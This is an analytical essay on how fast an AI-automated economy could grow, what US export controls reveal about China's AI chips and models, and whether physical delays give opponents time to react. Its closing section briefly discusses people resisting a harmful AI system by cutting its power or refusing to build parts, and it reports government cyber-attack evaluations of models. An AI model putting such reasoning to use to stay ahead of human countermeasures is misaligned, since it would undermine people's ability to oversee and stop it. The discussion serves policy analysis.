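*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's annual output. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital they need to grow at rate *g*. The von Neumann rate is the highest *g* at which some mix of industries can satisfy the equation.

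### What the American tables imply

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026) applies this calculation to 398 American industries, using 2017 tables. He starts with free labour and adds one complication at a time. The table gives his May 2026 revised figures for factories that run around the clock with normal maintenance stops and for factories that never stop.

| Complication added | Growth rate per year, with maintenance stops | Doubling time | Growth rate per year, never stopping | Doubling time |
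|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Delays before new capital is working | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

These rates compound continuously, so an economy growing at a rate of 0.59 is 80% larger after a year. If factories kept today's working hours, the rate would be 0.45 after accounting for construction delays, and the economy would double in about 18 months.

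Robots cost little compared with the value they could produce. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000. Working day and night at $30 an hour, it would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. For the AI that controls it, he uses an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second can match a human brain, although the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

By Binder's own figures, growth would be more than 40% slower if robots cost ten times as much and AI workers needed ten times as much compute. The growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the economy would take 18 months to double instead of 11. Binder nevertheless writes in his August essay that tenfold increases like these would not significantly affect growth.

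### How construction delays slow growth

A factory under construction ties up steel and machinery that produce nothing. The faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting, because those materials could have gone into something that was already producing. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* illustrates this with a simple formula:

*g* = *a*e⁻ᵍᴸ

Here *a* is how much new capital each unit of working capital makes in a year, and *L* is the delay in years before the new capital starts work. If *a* is 0.8 and there is no delay, the economy doubles in 10 months. A one-year delay lowers the growth rate to 0.49, and doubling takes 17 months. If engineers then made capital twice as productive, growth would rise only to 0.75, because the delay slows a faster-growing economy more.

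The main table assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction, since builders use materials throughout the project. Binder also tries an average delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.46 without the extra mining and energy costs. A two-year average corresponds to about four years of construction, roughly what TSMC needs to build a fab and bring it to full output. So even if every building in the economy took as long as a fab, output could still double in about 18 months.

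Consumption makes a larger difference. The last row of the table assumes that people reinvest a little over half of what they could, but Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If an automated economy reinvested only a fifth of its net output, it would double in about six years, which is still much faster than today.

American data do not seem to exaggerate the result. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 developed countries, using broader industry categories. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data have problems. The American rate on this measure is 0.54, equal to the average.

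### Mines, oil and electricity

Metals would barely slow the first few doublings. Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02. Copper is the most restrictive of the bulk metals. Ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper. Building an economy twice today's size would lower that to roughly 0.37%, so each tonne of copper would need about 40% more mining equipment. At ten times today's size, the ore would contain only about 0.15%. Much below that, copper atoms are bound within ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most electrical uses. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

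Oil would run short much sooner. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. Building and running an economy twice as large would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, and one five times as large would take 2,500–3,500 billion. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that replaced fossil fuels would grow more slowly. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage at the costs expected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45, and with nuclear power it falls to 0.50. Neither figure includes construction delays, and four hours of storage would not last a night. The main table shows a smaller drop, to 0.70, because it represents the switch by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction need. A doubling time of about a year therefore depends on burning a lot of fossil fuel, and Binder acknowledges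 that doubling would take closer to two years otherwise.

Better energy technology could remove much of this penalty. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes solar panels made to last one year instead of 25, which need far less material. Such a system would take about ten days to produce the energy used to make it, including its storage and 1,000 km of transmission lines. With factories and delays included, it could double about every 16 days.

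This result shows that physics allows energy production to double faster than it does now. It is poor evidence that anyone could build such a system soon, because the design relies on solar cells that nobody yet produces at scale. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would also run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present power use, so larger systems would need iodine from seawater and a different cell design.

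### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy could not start growing at its full rate because too little of its industry makes machines. Suppose that in the two-industry example the steelworks owned $150 million of the machinery and the machine shops only $50 million. The machine shops could make just $50 million of machines a year. After replacing worn-out machines, the economy would have $30 million left to expand with, so it would grow by 15% in the first year instead of 40%. It would have to expand its machine shops before it could grow by 40% a year.

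The United States is much further from the ideal mix for fast growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output, compared with 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction under 5%, compared with almost 20%.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how long the change would take. Suppose the existing economy produces *Y* a year and investors put a fraction *f* of that into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. The sector's capital, *K*, then changes as follows:

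d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is:

*K* = (*fY*/*g*)(eᵍᵗ − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. That takes capital of *kY*, where *k* is the capital needed for each unit of annual output. Setting *K* equal to *kY* and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)

The United States invests about 13% of its output in buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that went into an automated sector with a growth rate of 0.6 per year and three dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output, total output would double in 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of output, doubling would take 12.5 years. Cutting investment 130-fold adds only eight years because the sector soon supplies most of its own capital. Investors would have to hold back nearly all the money to delay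 the first doubling by decades.

The formula assumes that investors can buy the right machines as soon as they have the money. Binder's fuller model drops this assumption and follows 71 groups of industries, each limited by the equipment it already has. In this model, electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again. It grows slowly at first because power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital, whereas machinery and metal production start small and double within months. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

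In the early years, investors would bid up the prices of machines and materials and the wages of construction workers. Binder thinks idle factories would start up again and more people might work in factories during the boom.

Four years may be an underestimate, because the model has a planner who puts every machine where it will help growth most. Real companies would build some of the wrong factories. It could also be an overestimate, because the model starts from the economy of 2017, and AI companies are already paying for more turbines, transformers and chip factories. By the time AI can replace human labour, part of the shift towards heavy industry may be complete.

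### From AI-directed workers to tiny machines

Binder's main estimate assumes that technology stays fixed, while Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, considers how production might keep getting faster. It describes three successive stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories, and AI control of very small machines.

They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better-directed workers might double it, better-run companies triple it, and office workers who move to manual jobs double it again. This estimate looks too high. According to the evidence in Binder's *Part 3*, leading American plants produce about 50% more from the same inputs than average ones, and AI could plausibly remove the causes of only a third of the variation between plants. Twice as many manual workers would also need more machines.

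Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot factories would initially take about a year to double. Their first method starts from American manufacturers, which each year add value worth about half of their physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which factories could shorten by running day and night under AI management. The result agrees with Binder's estimate, but this is weak confirmation because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the method. Their second method starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost of new factories and savings on human office work, they again get about a year.

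They expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. Records from other industries suggest that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in five years and three months, instead of nine years at a constant rate. However, those industries had years to learn from each generation of equipment, so their records may not apply when a generation lasts a few months.

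In the last stage, they suggest that the number of machines might double in days or weeks, citing fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. Animals are complicated things that can copy themselves quickly, but nobody knows how to make machines that copy themselves as quickly and can also build a power station.

Binder's *Part 3* considers how growth could speed up without new inventions and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. An automated company would not need offices or a payroll department. It could also choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. A 1947-style steel mill, for example, needs many more workers but less capital per tonne. Binder is most confident about removing things that exist only for human workers. His limits on how much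 equipment could be lightened are rough estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

### How many humanoid robots could the world make?

Epoch AI's estimate starts from components and factories instead of whole industries. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them jumps at the end of 2027. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

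Building new factories would cause the first delay. A robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, although Western companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and roughly 40,000 people to build them.

Most robot components are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's high speed into enough force to move a limb, are not. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current output could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. Output of a second type of reducer limits production to the same number. Suppliers' expansion plans suggest that output will reach at least twice today's level by 2028 and four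 times by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold, because reducers, unlike chips, can be made without clean rooms or nanometre precision.

They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5–10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. The estimate leaves out any help that robots might give in building more robots. On this estimate, production three years after robots became capable enough would still be far below what would be needed to replace most manual workers.

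Humanoid robot production has grown quickly in 2026, though the exact rate is uncertain. The research firm IDC estimates that companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of the year, up 432% on a year earlier (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two lower estimates, of 19,100 and just over 22,000, but also a Chinese industry group's claim of more than 30,000 from China alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a still higher Chinese count. Many of these figures rely on manufacturers' own reports.

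Shipments kept rising after June. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). That is about as many as Epoch AI estimates for all of 2025, and an annual rate of about 64,000. From that rate, production would have to double roughly every 11 months to reach 1.5 million a year by the end of 2030, or every seven months to reach 10 million.

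Sales of humanoid robots have recently doubled about every six months, but Denain and Rivière warn against relying on that trend. Most buyers want them for research or publicity, and that demand will run out long before sales reach millions unless the robots become useful.

### What robots can do now

The best robot software can already control a humanoid's whole body, but it often fails at tasks that require hands. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can coordinate several robots and adapt to a new machine within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The results in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* vary widely between tasks.

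| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Pick an object from a shelf | 76% |
| Pick an object from a table | 68% |
| Pick an object from the floor | 46% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Close or open a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

These tests cover household tasks that vary from one attempt to the next, and a robot that repeats a single task in a factory can be much more reliable. But small error rates add up in longer jobs. A robot that completed each step 90% of the time would finish a ten-step job only 35% of the time, unless it could notice its errors and try again.

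Binder argues that poor control limits robots more than poor hardware does. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. If a machine can do skilled work under human control, better AI should be able to do that work with the same machine. This is a strong reply to doubts about dexterity, but it leaves open whether a $30,000 machine would survive years of factory work, which was part of Timothy B. Lee's objection.

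### Could one scarce component hold everything back?

Similar doubts predate Binder's series. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including production bottlenecks and regulation, to the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold.

Input-output tables can hide a bottleneck inside a broad industry. Reducers, for example, are a tiny part of the machinery sector but could limit humanoid production for years. Leading-edge chips may be a more serious bottleneck. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so he can multiply their cost without stopping growth. But his calculation assumes that extra spending will buy extra chips, which has been only partly true since 2023.

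Binder's *Part 3* also leaves out the time customers wait in a queue. It counts only the time needed to make a turbine or a transformer, on the grounds that long waits reflect a backlog of orders. That is reasonable for an economy that has already built enough factories, but in the first few years customers would still have to wait, as GE Vernova's do now.

The first robots might not need many new chips. On Binder's figures, a server with eight H100 chips could control about 30 robots working nonstop. Ten million robots would then need 2.7 million H100s, or about a sixth of the AI computing capacity running at the end of 2025. If the robots needed ten times as much computation, they would need more than all of that capacity. Robots would also compete for chips with AI systems doing office work and research.

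Sales of AI compute have recently doubled about every nine months, which is faster than Binder's model requires, since the economy in his model doubles every 14 months. But part of that growth came at the expense of other industries, and much of the rest came from better chip designs. If designs kept improving, chips would probably not prevent the whole economy from doubling every year, but if they stopped improving, the slow expansion of fabs could.

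Binder's *Part 4* concedes that chips and robots might limit growth more than energy does, and that their long supply chains make this hard to judge. It considers an economy that doubles in weeks. The bottleneck would be much worse at that speed, since a single wafer now takes months to process.

### Work that still needs people

Growth can depend heavily on automating new tasks, because faster machines help little when the tasks around them stay slow. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, 87% of American productivity growth up to 2023 disappears if businesses automate nothing further after 1950, even though machines and workers keep improving at their historical rates.

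Binder replies that people could move to whatever work remained. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At his growth rate, that would take around nine years, and he expects AI to learn the remaining tasks by then.

The reply is convincing for tasks that most people can learn quickly. It is less convincing for jobs such as maintaining lithography machines, where full training takes about two years and only a few companies can provide it. The room for growth also shrinks rapidly if more tasks are left to people. If people had to do one task in five, output could grow only fivefold. Jones and Tonetti's result is compatible with Binder's estimate because Binder's model assumes that every task needed for production is already automated. Together they suggest that growth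 could stay fairly ordinary while automation was incomplete, then speed up sharply as it neared completion.

### Would owners and governments go ahead?

Binder's figures describe how fast an economy could grow if people chose to invest. A commenter who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

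Investors would have a strong incentive to fund a factory that could reproduce its own value in about a year, since it would earn far more than almost any investment today. But companies have to believe that demand will last before they build, which is why turbine makers have expanded cautiously despite their long backlog. They would need to see much shorter payback times in practice before they changed their plans, which could slow expansion, particularly in the first few years.

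Binder expects regulation to delay automated factories but doubts that it could stop them. If one American state banned them, investors could build in a neighboring one, and if one country refused them, others would gain a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the United States and China to stop them would work only if it kept the technology out of every other country.

His claim that someone could build an automated economy "almost anywhere" is doubtful for the early years. A country would need advanced chips and precise machine tools, most of which are made by a few companies in a few countries. Governments that agreed to restrict those exports could make it very hard for other countries to start. The restrictions would have less effect on a country that already had enough robots and chip factories to make its own replacements.

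## What does China's effort to replace foreign chips show?

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. This is the closest case to an experiment in how a rich, technically capable state manages without them. Four years later, China's leading AI chip designer, Huawei, produces less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months.

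### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them, some chipmaking equipment and certain work by Americans, according to a later BIS notice. In October 2023, BIS revised the limits on chips and added more types of chipmaking equipment. It also extended the licence requirement for equipment, which had applied to China and Macau, to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

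Companies could legally sell HBM to China until December 2024, when BIS added controls on it and further limits on equipment. The next month, BIS set out extra checks for the fabs and packaging companies that make advanced chips for others.

Policy then tightened in some ways and loosened in others. Nvidia sold none of its H20 chips, a weakened model designed for China, there in its second quarter of 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In January 2026, however, BIS published conditions for licensing some advanced chip exports, including laboratory tests of every shipment and a list of remote users in China and several other countries. If licences allowed Nvidia to sell China three million H200 chips in 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated, those chips would provide more AI computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

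BIS (2026) announced the latest rule in November to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on shipments by renting chips in third-country data centres. Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a high risk of diversion, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

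### What Huawei can build

Epoch AI compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

| Median estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute produced in 2026, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Compute produced in 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |
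| Transistors per square millimetre, newest process in 2026 | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each Huawei chip does roughly a seventh as much computing as an Nvidia chip. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Much of the difference comes from lithography. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns with older deep-ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times. This slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best mass-production process is 7 nm, and Epoch expects it to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent this decade. China is developing its own advanced lithography machines but probably won't have them until after 2030, at least eight years after the first American controls.

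Another handicap is low yield, the share of dies (pieces of silicon) that work. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC made many of them. Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres for the 950, which relies more on SMIC. Epoch thinks it did so because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. If SMIC could make 137-square-millimetre phone chips with a 70% yield, the same density of defects would leave only about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies working, compared with 35% at 400 square millimetres.

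Memory is currently the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia gets 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing for each gigabyte. By these estimates, the chips Nvidia produces have about 200 times the total computing power of those Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone.

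Huawei has narrowed that gap to about 25-fold by using other memory. Around 750,000 of its 2026 chips use a slower type that Chinese companies can make in quantity, and about 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Based on Epoch's figures for each chip, those with foreign HBM account for roughly two-fifths of Huawei's computing output this year. The stockpile should run out before 2027.

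The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to start 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. This would cut Nvidia's advantage in memory to 11-fold. But Nvidia's chips are also improving and by then should do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so the gap in computing power would still be about 100-fold. Epoch estimates that, even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

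Comparing chips by peak computing speed exaggerates Huawei's weakness for some work. When a model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time moving data than calculating. If Ascend chips cost $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, they provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM alone would still be only about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028.

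Huawei also hopes to get around the lithography limit by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another. It plans to match the density of a 1.4 nm process this way by 2031, and export controls do not cover most of the equipment needed to bond the layers. But its first stacked AI chip is not due until 2030, while Nvidia should have one in 2028, made with a much finer process.

### Horinger and DeepSeek

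Satellite images give a separate check on how much computing China has installed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much heat the servers give off, and concluded that four buildings suited to AI could support 286 MW of IT power. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside.

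Epoch concludes that three buildings at Horinger were running by November, with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is far below Colossus 2's capacity. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Epoch has examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

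China's plentiful electricity partly makes up for its weaker chips. If the four buildings are about the same size, Horinger gets roughly half as much computing from each megawatt as the first Colossus did in 2024. China has enough power to accept this inefficiency, but it would still need far more chips to build an equivalent of Colossus 2.

Chinese developers have found Huawei's chips easier to use for running models than for training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users, and had no plans to train on them. Those 160,000 chips are half of the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make this year, and would provide about as much computing power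 as Horinger has now. The schedule depends on how quickly Huawei can make the chips.

Training on Chinese chips is improving too. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China's AI self-reliance* reports that a team that included Huawei used Ascend 910C chips for the later stages of training DeepSeek V4 Pro. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports that Huawei did all the initial training of its own 505-billion-parameter model on the older Ascend 910B. Developers can now train a large model with the software for Ascend chips, but Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

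### How far behind the models are

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models range from a few weeks to nine months.

| Estimate | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| US government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests for the same model | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| UK government estimate for open models | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Most favourable view of Kimi K3 | July 2026 | A couple of weeks |
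| Press forecast of where the gap may go | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The eight-month figure comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that developers could not have trained on, which makes its estimate more reliable than DeepSeek's. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

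The gap varied greatly between subjects. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of translating code between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means programming the parts of software that users see. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as writing that China had "caught up".

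Harder tests a week later gave evidence against this. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Given 41 browser weaknesses, the American models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The British institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

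These results best fit a lag of four to eight months for Chinese models, with a wider gap on the hardest tasks than on common ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives the upper figure of nine months and cites export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying from American models as reasons the gap may soon grow. These comparisons all leave out the systems that developers use internally before release.

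### Why the model gap is so much smaller

Part of the answer is that a developer eight months behind the leader can manage with roughly a sixth to a thirteenth of the leader's training compute. Developers have increased training compute about 4.5-fold a year, so a leading model trained today probably used about 2.7 times as much as one from eight months ago. Algorithms have also improved threefold to tenfold a year, which lowers the compute needed to match the older model by another factor of 2 to 5.

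That is close to the actual difference between the countries. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. The 25-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei is larger because it leaves out the foreign chips in China. National totals are only a rough guide to individual training runs, but they suggest an eight-month lag is about what we should expect from China's shortage of chips.

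Many of those foreign chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute. Trade records offer some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

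Huawei's own chips also depended on foreign parts. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in breach of the controls, enough to supply much of its production in 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the final months before the December 2024 rule took effect. Advance warning of the rule gave them time to build a stockpile that lasted almost two years.

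Chinese companies could, in many cases, legally rent chips abroad until November. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that they have access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s through foreign cloud services in 2026, and that this is forecast to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's output for the year.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. These answers serve as worked examples, so developers need fewer expensive experiments to find methods that work. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents that found increasingly sophisticated use of distillation. Reuters warns that the practice could undercut the chip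 controls. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Kimi K3's uneven results fit that accusation, because distillation should help most with tasks that the examples cover, but a model trained without it could have the same weaknesses.

Chinese laboratories have become good at using little compute. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that scarce chips pushed them towards efficient methods, which they often publish. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Other Chinese developers can reuse a published improvement without paying for the experiments behind it, though American developers can too.

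### What fewer chips cost China

The chip industry provides the strongest evidence that physical bottlenecks will slow AI. China had money, engineers, government support and eager customers, but it still cannot make enough HBM or any EUV machines. The delay is far longer than the time needed to build a fab, because China also has to recreate the companies that supply fabs.

The chip shortage limits how much AI China can supply more than it limits how good Chinese models are. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones, but that the United States would keep a large advantage in total compute and that this would matter for the wider economy. The prediction has held up fairly well. DeepSeek's planned Ascend cluster would have about 5% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad because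 it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although lower prices and a different market probably explain some of the gap.

People who think bottlenecks offer little protection can point out that China came within months of the frontier with a seventh of the American compute, and that dangerous abilities spread along with useful ones. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before. Moonshot planned to publish the model for anyone to download, so a shortage of chips in China would not stop people elsewhere from running it on their own hardware.

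But following is easier than leading, because distillation and published research help a developer reach abilities that someone else already has. Both would help much less if American companies kept their best models private. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China achieves with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation and other routes. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A follower that relied on copying would soon slow down too, but one with its own sources of progress could catch up.

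An eight-month lag would also matter more if AI research sped up. If the leader progressed ten times faster and the follower stayed eight months behind, the gap in ability would equal nearly seven years of progress at today's pace.

### Why the controls are a poor experiment

China's case is a poor test of what happens when a country is denied foreign chips, because China kept getting them through smugglers, shell companies and foreign data centres. John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on China, said that China had exploited loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). US rules also changed too often for anyone to measure the effect of a single policy. The small gap between US and Chinese models is therefore weak evidence of what China could have achieved with only its own chips.

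China's case may also exaggerate how slowly hardware can expand. An American or Taiwanese company building another fab can order EUV machines from ASML, though it may have to wait, while China has to develop its own. China's difficulties are therefore better evidence about a country cut off from its suppliers than about an AI company with money and willing partners.

We also don't know what would have happened without the controls. China was working on its own chips long before 2022, and Huawei might have had fewer customers if Chinese companies could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted. The controls may have slowed Chinese AI in the short term while giving China's chip industry a protected market.

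A better test is beginning now, as the HBM stockpile runs out and the rule on remote access takes effect. If enforcement holds and Chinese models stay four to eight months behind through 2028, compute will look much less important to a follower than the hardware figures suggest. If the gap grows well beyond a year, stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips probably hid much of the effect of having less compute.

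## Do the delays give opponents time to react?

Physical delays help opponents who already have the powers they need, but are often too short for those who first have to create them. A new fab takes years to build, and a government can stop a shipment of chipmaking machines within days under existing law. If the government had to pass a new law first, the fab might open before the law took effect. If a new model ran on existing chips, the government would have only hours or days to react.

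### Who has to react, and how fast

An opponent may be a rival state, a government dealing with a company, or people resisting a harmful AI system. A rival state can speed up its own projects, cut off supplies or sabotage the other side's data centres. A government can inspect a company on its territory, fine it or order it to stop. People resisting a harmful AI could cut its power or refuse to make parts for it, as long as it still depended on human workers.

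All of them have time to react if

*N* + *D* + *A* < *B*

Here *B* is the time from the builder's decision until the new hardware starts to have the effect its opponents fear. *N* is the time opponents take to notice the project and understand why it matters, *D* is the time they take to decide what to do, and *A* is the time before their action takes effect. If a fab takes 36 months to build but opponents don't realise what it is for until month 30, they have six months left to decide and act. Noticing a month sooner helps them as much as construction taking a month longer.

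### What outsiders can see

A leading-edge fab is very hard to hide. It needs EUV machines, which customers have to order from ASML at least a year ahead, so anyone who could see ASML's order book would learn of a new fab long before it made a chip.

Large data centres are also visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site, based on such images, could be wrong by about a factor of two. That precision is enough to show that a rival has built something big, but much less useful for checking whether a country is keeping to an agreed limit on chips.

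Orders for turbines and grid connections can give opponents years of warning, but builders in a hurry avoid the queues for both. xAI did this at its first Colossus site by using mobile gas turbines. Residents objected to the turbines, but the whole project took only 122 days.

Chips are easier to hide than buildings. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times the low end, even though the United States had been trying to stop the trade for three years.

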